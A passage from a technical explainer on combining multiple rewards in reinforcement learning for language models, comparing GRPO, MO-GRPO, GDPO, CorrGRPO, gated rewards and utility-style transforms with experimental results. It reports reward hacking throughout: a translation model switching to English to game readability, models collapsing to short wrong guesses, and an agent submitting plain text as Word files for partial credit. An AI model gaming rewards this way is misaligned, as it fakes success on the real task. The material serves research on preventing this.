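Standardizing each reward separately also makes its units irrelevant, so a developer can multiply a reward by ten or add 100 to it without changing any advantage. The method is still a weighted sum, in which each reward gets a weight of $1/\sigma_i$ that the algorithm recalculates for every prompt.

### Readable Japanese that was not Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation with three language models of about 3 billion parameters. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini also compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model, which scores 50% by definition. These comparisons were not used in training. The table also includes Dr. GRPO, a variant that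 subtracts the group mean from the total but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Method | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
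| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. The Llama model was the most extreme case. The readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to avoid them by not writing in Japanese. When asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it answered with a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO version answered in somewhat clumsy Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

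This failure did not require a large difference in scale. Across the types of text in the test set, the standard deviation of the readability scores was only 2.2 to 3.4 times that of the BLEURT scores. These figures describe variation between translations of different texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group. But if two uncorrelated rewards are added and one has three times the standard deviation of the other, the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with the larger-scale reward and 0.32 with the smaller.

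How much MO-GRPO helps depends heavily on how easily the model can exploit the rewards. In the same experiment with Chinese, Llama produced text in another language for 14.7% of sentences before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The judge preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 33.2% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 71.7% of the time. The researchers then repaired the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text that was not Chinese. With the penalty, GRPO used the wrong language for 1.2% of sentences, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Repairing the reward therefore improved GRPO's translations nearly as much as switching to MO-GRPO did.

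Results with larger models were mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved readability without reducing accuracy, so there was little for MO-GRPO to correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still lost some accuracy under GRPO and gained some under MO-GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested two strongly opposed rewards. They trained models to follow general instructions, with one reward from a preference model that tends to favour long answers and another for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the preference score was 5.51 and the length score 0.44. The researchers think a model should stay close to its starting point in this case, because both rewards matter. But the scores would also change little if the standardized rewards largely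 cancelled each other out, in which case the training achieved very little.

### GDPO and the size of a group's advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, take the same first step for a different reason. They are concerned that GRPO gives identical advantages to groups from which the model should learn different amounts.

When a group has only two responses, GRPO's advantages show which response has the higher total reward but not how much higher it is. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, so the better response satisfies one more objective than the other. In another group the totals are 0 and 2, so the better response satisfies both objectives and the other satisfies neither. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and totals of 1 and 2 give the same result. These values follow Liu and colleagues, who calculate the standard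 deviation with a divisor of $n-1$. With a divisor of $n$, as in the worked examples above, they would be −1 and 1.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) standardizes each reward within the group before adding the results. If a group's two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, they differ on one reward, which contributes −0.71 and 0.71, and tie on the other, which contributes nothing. If the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute, and the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as in the first group.

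So far this is MO-GRPO. GDPO then adds a step. With $S$ for the sum of a response's standardized rewards, the final advantage is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{S - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the responses to all the prompts in the batch. Without this step the advantages would grow as developers added rewards, because the sum of $K$ uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$. The division applies equally to every response in the batch, so it preserves the two-to-one ratio between the groups and the balance between the rewards. Liu and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

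They slightly overstate their argument about lost distinctions. They also describe three responses that each total 1, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. They write that GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages where GRPO gives none. But the standardized rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every response, so GDPO learns no more from this group than GRPO does.

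Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the argument to continuous scores. They train models to describe images, with rewards for correctness, coverage and good writing. They prove that if the rewards are added first, then for fixed competing responses, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, so different combinations with the same total get the same advantage. Standardizing each reward first breaks those ties, and they report better results than with plain GRPO. Standardizing changes the rate at which one reward can make up for another, but the result is still a weighted sum, so it also creates new near-ties between other combinations.

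### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues applied GDPO to tool calling, in which a model must write a correctly structured request to an outside program. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. The format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on whether the model named the right tool and filled in the right parameters. The table gives average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard over five training runs.

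| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures and at both sizes, although the gain in format was only 0.6 points for the larger model. Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, so that totals of 0 and 1 would get different advantages from totals of 0 and 2. The model learned to call tools about as accurately as with GRPO, but it averaged 0% on format, which means that all five runs failed to learn it.

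The difference in ranges probably explains this. When four responses in a group differ only in format, their rewards differ by at most 1 point, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and so gives them full-sized advantages. Without that division, the format difference would be small compared with the differences of several points that correctness produces on other prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward cannot balance two rewards within a group, but it does keep groups in which the wider-ranging reward varies from outweighing other groups.

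The 0% result also weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation of why GDPO works. They count how many distinct advantages each method can produce and treat a higher count as a better training signal. Dropping the standard deviation from GRPO raises the count slightly, but it gave by far the worst formatting. The balance between the rewards seems to matter more than the number of distinct advantages.

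The same researchers trained models on mathematics with two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit in 6.5% rather than 10.8% of its responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO kept to the limit better on all five benchmarks but was more accurate on only three. (They also tried weights and conditional rewards, because the length reward was much easier to earn.)

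Other groups have found smaller differences. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report an average accuracy gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards each. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 percentage points at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the fourth. Standardizing each reward separately therefore looks like a safe default with an uncertain benefit. It helps most when the rewards differ in spread and the one with the widest spread is easy to exploit.

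### Other ways to set the scale

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is one way to put rewards on a common scale. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 10 on some reward. The table applies four methods to these scores. In this example, the frozen statistics are a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, taken from the rewards of an earlier version of the model, and the method that uses them cuts off values beyond 5.

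| Score | Standardized in the group | Frozen statistics | Min-max | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Min-max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so a single extreme score squeezes the others together. Ranking keeps only the order, so it is less sensitive to extreme scores, but if the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 10, it treats the step from 3 to 10 as no bigger than the step from 1 to 2.

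In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer medical questions using reward statistics fixed before reinforcement learning begins. They sample many responses from the model after SFT and record the mean and standard deviation of each reward. Throughout training, they use these numbers to rescale the rewards, limit extreme values, add the results and pass the total to GRPO. They freeze the statistics because those taken from the current model shift quickly early in training, which destabilizes the target. However, frozen statistics go out of date. As a model becomes safer, its harmlessness reward varies less and loses influence, and frozen statistics don't correct for this.

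Ichihara and colleagues compared frozen and per-group statistics on Japanese translation. The model kept writing in Japanese with both, and per-group statistics did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than whether the algorithm recalculates it for every group. They also warn that frozen statistics may not suit every kind of text. In their data, one model's readability scores averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts. If a single frozen mean is the baseline for both, most news translations score below it and most posts score above it, whatever the quality of the translation. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem because GRPO subtracts the group's own mean afterwards.

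The most recent comparison of ranking with min-max scaling found little difference. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (October 2026) train one model to follow whatever balance between objectives the user states in the prompt. During training, a second component, the adversary, increases the share of balances that the model serves worst. It rates responses by a smoothed rank within the batch, so that no reward dominates its choice of balances. Replacing the ranks with min-max scaling barely changed the resulting trade-offs between objectives. This is weak evidence about training in general, because only the adversary used the rescaled rewards, while the model trained on the weighted sum of the raw rewards.

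Some robotics researchers deliberately avoid standardizing each reward separately. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) train robots on many reward terms at once, such as one for reaching a target speed and another for saving energy. They calculate an advantage for each term, centre it, and divide all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum. This gives the total a variance of 1 and preserves the ratios between the terms, which standardizing each term separately would erase.

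This is the same order of operations as in GRPO, but applied deliberately and to a whole batch. A difference in scale carries information if an engineer made the speed term ten times as large as the energy term because speed matters more, but it is an accident if two graders happen to use different ranges. No formula can distinguish these cases from the numbers alone. A developer who wants a common scale but unequal importance can standardize the rewards first and then weight them, which Ichihara and colleagues propose as an extension and GDPO allows.

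### Near-constant rewards and small groups

Dividing by a small standard deviation makes small differences large, which can be useful for strongly correcting rare failures. Suppose one of eight responses is unsafe and scores 0 for harmlessness while the others score 1. The standard deviation is 0.33, so the unsafe response gets a standardized score of −2.65 and each safe one gets 0.38. But if 99% of the model's responses are safe, about 92% of groups of eight contain no unsafe response, and those groups provide no harmlessness signal under any of these methods.

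The same division causes trouble when the reward is a noisy continuous score. Suppose all eight responses are equally safe, but a reward model gives them scores between 0.990 and 0.994 for reasons unrelated to safety. Standardizing gives these differences the same spread as real differences in helpfulness, so half of the resulting signal is noise.

Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues rely on it to stabilize rewards that barely vary, such as a format reward that every response earns. This works when all the scores are equal, because the numerator is then also zero. It does much less to suppress noise. The code for MO-GRPO uses a constant of 0.0001, which shrinks the standardized values by only 9% if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.001. A larger constant, or a minimum spread below which the reward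 is ignored, would suppress more noise, but either would bring back a number that depends on the reward's units. Frozen statistics handle this case better, because a reward whose spread has collapsed stays small.

Adding the rewards before standardizing them has its own noise problem, which Chen, van Krieken and colleagues also describe. When two rewards oppose each other, their total may hardly vary even though each reward does. Suppose one of two responses scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the other scores 1 and 4.9. The totals are 6 and 5.9, and GRPO turns that gap of 0.1 into the same advantages as a gap of 10. Standardizing each reward separately gives both responses an advantage of zero, which is more sensible when the totals are nearly tied.

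Standard deviations are less reliable when estimated from small groups. For normally distributed scores, an estimate from 64 responses is typically off by about 9%, one from eight responses by about 26% and one from four by about 40%. Since the weights are the inverse of these estimates, the balance between the rewards varies from prompt to prompt. With two responses, weighting removes all information about how far apart the scores are. Ichihara and colleagues' theorems assume very large groups, but small groups did no visible damage in their experiment on Japanese translation. With groups of two, four and six, MO-GRPO's accuracy score stayed at 0.68 or 0.69 and its readability score at 0.75 or 0.76. Over the same range, GRPO's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64 while its readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87.

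### Counting the same reward twice

Rewards with equal spread can still have unequal influence when some of them are correlated. Suppose a developer adds three standardized rewards, two of them identical and the third uncorrelated with them. By the MO-GRPO formula, each of the identical rewards has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third has a correlation of 0.45.

Hu and colleagues address overlap in CorrGRPO, published in September 2026. They start from the fact that the variance of a total equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. GRPO divides by the square root of that sum, so it automatically shrinks the advantages when rewards rise and fall together. A reward with a wide spread dominates this adjustment too. CorrGRPO therefore replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation $\rho_{lm}$:

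$$A = \frac{\sum_l \big(r_l - \text{mean}(r_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

If a developer includes the same reward twice, the advantage doesn't change, because the numerator doubles and the four correlations of 1 give a denominator of 2.

This protection is limited because the numerator is still the raw total and the denominator is the same for every response in the group. CorrGRPO therefore changes how strongly each group affects the update, but not the balance of rewards within the group. If there is a third reward, the duplicated one still counts double against it, and a reward with a wide spread still dominates one with a narrow spread. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also makes the advantages ten times as large, which does not happen in GRPO.

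Hu and colleagues nevertheless report clear gains. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.12% of a set of programming problems after CorrGRPO, compared with 15.79% after GRPO and 16.23% after GDPO. In a test close to the problem of helpfulness and harmlessness, they also trained agents, which are models that act through software tools. One reward was for completing the user's task and another was for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO completed 84.36% of tasks while under attack, compared with 66.92% after GRPO, but the share of successful attacks rose from 0% to 1.54%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a measure that combines the two aims fell from 80.26% to 79.62%.

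The gains may not come from the correlations. CorrGRPO also removes GRPO's division by the spread, since with a single reward its denominator is 1 and it becomes Dr. GRPO, and that change alone could matter. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues rewarded programs for running without errors and for passing all tests. The share that ran stayed at around 94%, while the share that passed rose from 36% to 54%. If every group had matched these averages, the correlation would have risen from 0.19 to 0.27, which enlarges the denominator by only 3.5%. When they added the correlation-based denominator to GDPO, the average over four coding benchmarks fell from 48.88% to 48.21%. GDPO has already given the rewards similar spreads, so the new denominator does little more than rescale the whole batch.

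Reducing the weights of overlapping rewards changes the balance directly. Xu and colleagues divide each reward's weight by 1 plus the sum of its absolute correlations with the others. Two copies of one reward then get half a weight each and together count as one. Because the formula ignores the sign of a correlation, it also reduces the weight of a reward that is negatively correlated with the rest. If four objectives coincide and a harmlessness reward has a correlation of −0.5 with each of them, the four end up with a combined weight of 0.89 and harmlessness with 0.33. That ratio of 2.7 is better than the original 4 but still above 2, the limit at which harmlessness starts to fall. Hu and colleagues mention another approach, RDPO, which transforms the rewards to remove their overlap before adding them.

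### Equal influence is a choice

A developer who standardizes rewards and then adds them is assuming that they all matter equally. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor assumption when one reward concerns safety and another style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. For instance, if raters often disagree about one quality, the gaps between its reward scores are small, and standardizing enlarges them to match the gaps for a quality on which raters agree. This makes sense if the first quality matters as much and is just harder to judge, but not if the disagreement means that its scores are mostly guesswork.

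Xu and colleagues rescaled the rewards, then adjusted their weights at every training step so that each reward supplied an equal share of the total. The scores swung up and down, and the model's use of image search collapsed. They call the cause "semantic blindness". Formatting was easy to learn, so its score rose and the algorithm cut its weight. The model's formatting then got worse, the weight went back up, and the cycle repeated. On 100 difficult medical questions, physicians found 21 severe errors in this model's answers and 9 in those of a model trained with reward weights that also depended on difficulty, confidence and overlap.

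The experiment is weaker evidence against giving rewards equal influence than it appears. Xu and colleagues measured each reward's share by its average score, but a reward's influence on the model depends on how much its scores vary between responses. Adding a constant to one reward would have changed its measured share without changing what the model could learn from it. The algorithm was equalizing average scores, whereas MO-GRPO and GDPO equalize how much the scores vary.

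A more basic objection applies to any method that standardizes rewards within each prompt. Suppose that every response to the request for a senator's home address either supplies it or declines, and that the responses get the scores Vu and colleagues reported. After standardizing, the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so training doesn't push the model towards declining, even though supplying the address lowers the harmlessness score far more than it raises the helpfulness score. The rewards also cancel in the phishing case, where the choice is between a bare refusal and a refusal with lawful advice.

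If the developer gave harmlessness a slightly larger weight, the model would learn to decline the first request, but it would also learn to leave out the lawful advice in the second. A larger weight on helpfulness reverses both results, so no fixed pair of weights on the standardized scores gives the sensible answer in both cases. The plain sum of the raw scores does, because it favours declining in the first case and giving advice in the second. The size of a gap is an imperfect guide to what is at stake, but standardizing within the prompt discards it. Frozen statistics divide every helpfulness score by one number and every harmlessness score by another. This puts the two rewards on a common scale and still lets a large gap on one prompt count for more than a small gap on another.

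## When one objective is easier, and alternatives to a weighted sum

Standardizing gives rewards the same spread, but it doesn't make them equally hard to earn. A model can meet a length limit by stopping early, and it can satisfy most harmlessness graders by refusing. Solving a competition problem or giving sound advice takes skill that the model may not have yet. When a developer sums an easy reward and a hard one, the easy one can dominate training even if both range from 0 to 1 and have equal weight.

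### How the easier reward takes over

Rewards that are hard to earn give the model fewer useful comparisons. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and meets the length limit half the time. About 66% of groups of eight responses then contain no correct answer and provide no training signal for correctness, while fewer than 1% are entirely within the limit or entirely over it. *SMOPD* (2026) points out that standardizing each reward separately does not solve this.

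The easier behavior may also earn the higher total. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that can favor either of two rewards, such as correctness and brevity. In one example, a quick guess is always brief and is correct 10% of the time, while careful work is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The guess earns 1.10 points on average and careful work earns 1.01. They prove that an idealized form of GRPO then ends up always guessing, whatever mix of behaviors it starts from. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit when only one is earned. In a simulation that began with 45% careful work and 5% guessing, careful work became more common at first, but guessing then replaced it. MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately, ended the same way.

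The optimization worked in this example. The model found the behavior with the highest total, but the total poorly described what a developer would want. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity, careful work scores 0.83 and a guess scores 0.19.

Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded mathematical answers for accuracy, format and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and with equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The typical response had become short, well formatted and wrong, which earns 2 of the 3 points. A correct response could have earned all 3, but once almost every response in a group is wrong, comparing them gives little information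 about how to answer correctly. After training, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 37.5%, down from 55.9%. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9%, so the easy rewards don't always lower accuracy overall.

### Lowering the weight of a length limit

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their mathematics experiments with a length limit. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 of the 500 steps. Even so, the GDPO model's accuracy on AIME ended slightly below the 29.8% it had scored before training, though its answers were shorter.

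The researchers then tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. They also tested a conditioned length reward, which the model earns only if the answer is correct as well:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response has at most 4,000 tokens and is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

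The table gives accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over the limit. Before training, the model scored 55.4% and went over the limit in 85.6% of responses.

| Method | Weight on length | Accuracy, plain length reward | Over the limit | Accuracy, conditioned length reward | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
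| GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight of the plain length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit and raised accuracy by 1.9 points under GRPO and 0.7 points under GDPO. Even at a quarter of the original weight, neither method regained the accuracy the model had before training.

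With GRPO, part of the explanation is that the algorithm can cancel the weight altogether, as Li and colleagues show. Suppose none of eight responses is correct and four of them are short. If the weight on length is $w$, the short responses score $w$ and the long ones score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both $w/2$, so the advantages are 1 and −1 for any positive $w$. On problems that the model can't solve yet, GRPO therefore favors short responses just as strongly when the developer gives length a small weight as when the weight is large.

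GDPO applies the weight after standardizing, so the weight isn't erased, yet its results were not much more sensitive to the weight. This is probably because the weight matters most when the model has to choose between brevity and correctness. If two responses are equally right or equally wrong, any positive weight favors the shorter one, and the model may be able to learn this in 500 steps even from a weak signal.

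Weights were also an unreliable remedy in other experiments. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a deliberately useless second reward, which they gave whenever the final answer was a negative number. With 90% of the weight on correctness, a 4-billion-parameter model resisted the useless reward, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a different failure in models that write formal descriptions of processes. A Llama model did worse on every quality measure with each of three weighted rewards than with the unweighted reward, although the weights partly steered a Qwen model.

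### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

With the conditioned reward, a short wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't get the length reward just by stopping early. Correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training and then recovered. All three GDPO models scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model. This is a small gain on a test of 30 problems, but average accuracy over five benchmarks also rose, from 68.0% before training to 70.4% with a length weight of 1.

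The drawback of conditioning the reward is a looser length limit, because the conditioned reward doesn't encourage short responses to problems the model can't solve. Under GDPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The tradeoff was worse under GRPO, where conditioning the reward at full weight gave 53.3% accuracy with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Cutting the plain reward's weight to 0.25 gave the same accuracy with only 4.9% over it. Changing the weight had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditioned, with lower weights leading to more responses over the limit.

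Li and colleagues test a similar rule on a harder case. With $C$ for correctness and $B$ for brevity, both 0 or 1, their gated reward is

$$r = C\,\frac{1 + \lambda B}{1 + \lambda}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. These values are half the totals from Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward at full weight. The factor of 2 has no effect under GRPO, so the two rules are equivalent there. In this experiment, Qwen3-4B earned the brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens.

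| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| $C$ alone | 63.4% | 310 |
| $(C + B)/2$ | 22.0% | 9 |
| $0.9C + 0.1B$ | 21.3% | 9 |
| $C$ and $B$ standardized separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| The smaller of $C$ and $B$ | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gated | 58.1% | 175 |

Most of the combined rewards produced a model that writes only a nine-token guess. This failure is more surprising for the smaller-of-the-two rule, which gives no reward for brevity alone. But the rule also gives no reward for a long correct answer, and before training only 0.3% of the model's responses were both correct and short. A nine-token guess is right often enough that guessing is an easier way to earn the reward than learning to solve problems concisely. The gate avoids this by giving half the reward for any correct answer, so the model can learn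 to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

Developers have also used gates in practice. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on a small budget, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends gating on correctness when a model exploits a combined reward. The easy objective can also be the gate. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent trained to produce office documents. Some of its submissions were plain text saved under a Word extension, but a grader that read only the text still gave them partial credit. The fix was to multiply the grader's score by 1 for a valid file and 0 for an invalid one. Without this check, the training reward collapsed after step 40.

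To use a gate, a developer has to choose which objective comes first, and both orders have drawbacks for helpfulness and harmlessness. If helpfulness is the gate, a helpful but harmful answer earns 0.5 and a refusal earns nothing. If harmlessness is the gate, a bare refusal earns a guaranteed 0.5, which is better than trying to help whenever the attempt is more likely than not to be harmful. Li and colleagues choose the gate by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. In their experiments this method always selected correctness, but they acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little may not be the one that matters.

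### The log-sigmoid transform

A gate works best with yes-or-no checks, while reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness return continuous scores. An earlier approach reshapes each score before adding, so that a high score on one objective can't easily make up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by defining a good response as one that raters would prefer to some reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the response's score on objective $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference. If raters judge a given response's helpfulness and harmlessness independently, the probability that it is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product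 into a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The KL-penalized objective motivates the logarithm. Its best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{u/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, this factor equals the probability that the response is good on both counts.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The balanced one has a 0.9 probability of being good on each objective, while the lopsided one has a probability of 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference, are 2.20 and 2.20 for the balanced response and −0.20 and 4.60 for the lopsided one. Each pair adds up to about 4.4, so a plain sum rates the responses equally. The probability of being good on both objectives is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so training on the transformed sum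 multiplies the model's odds of producing the balanced response rather than the lopsided one by 1.8.

The slope of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, so a small improvement counts for 0.95 of its raw value when the response scores 3 points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 at 3 points above. This limits how much the model can gain by raising an already high score, which it often does by exploiting errors in the reward model.

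The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using reward models fitted to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums, and counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when they skipped reinforcement learning and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses, so the advantage does not depend on the training algorithm. The definition of a win favors the transformed sum, because the transform was designed to produce responses that satisfy both objectives.

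A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so a transform that is steep at some scores and flat at others needs a reference score for each prompt. When Wang and colleagues used a constant reference of 0 in a helpfulness experiment, the transform did worse than the raw reward. They therefore estimated the references from the starting model's responses to each prompt. For reinforcement learning on both objectives, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile, because the best weighted sum had also given helpfulness slightly more weight. A higher reference keeps an objective influential for longer, so the developer still sets the balance between objectives, but through the references instead of the weights.

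### The Inada-inspired transform

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good, such as bread, that is extremely valuable to someone who has none and adds almost nothing for someone who has plenty. With a threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable score and a penalty factor $k$, the version they chose is

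$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau, \\ k\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

A more general formula has a third parameter for how quickly the upper part flattens. The lower part is a straight line, so its slope is steep but finite, whereas the economic conditions would require an infinite slope.

They applied the transform only to the harmlessness reward, with $\tau = 0$ and $k = 2$, and added the raw helpfulness reward. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 and 1. Both raw totals are 3. After the transform, the harmful response totals $5 - 4 = 1$ and the harmless one totals $2 + 0.69 = 2.69$.

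The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on the transformed reward and asked a larger model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the transformed-reward model won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties. The plain-sum model had learned some crude tricks. For example, when asked for hot dog toppings, it suggested none and added a smiley face and a medical disclaimer.

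The evidence for this curve is weak, because the researchers searched for the best transform settings but compared them with only one plain sum, with equal weights. A larger weight on harmlessness might have done as well. Reducing $k$ from 2 to 1 also had a puzzling effect. It gave the harmlessness reward the same slope as in the plain sum for low scores and a gentler slope for high scores, so the model should have become more willing to help. Instead it became evasive, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. The researchers report that the method is sensitive to its settings. Their best threshold was a constant 0, the kind of fixed reference that had failed for Wang and colleagues, although the two experiments used different curves and transformed different rewards.

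### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI adopted a simpler formula for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked, and can also be high if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives.

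If one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for each, both sums are 1.0, so an unweighted sum ranks them equally. The products are 0.09 and 0.25, so multiplying the scores ranks the balanced response higher.

The gradient shows why. If $h$ and $s$ were smooth functions of the model's parameters, the product rule would give

$$\nabla r = s\,\nabla h + h\,\nabla s.$$

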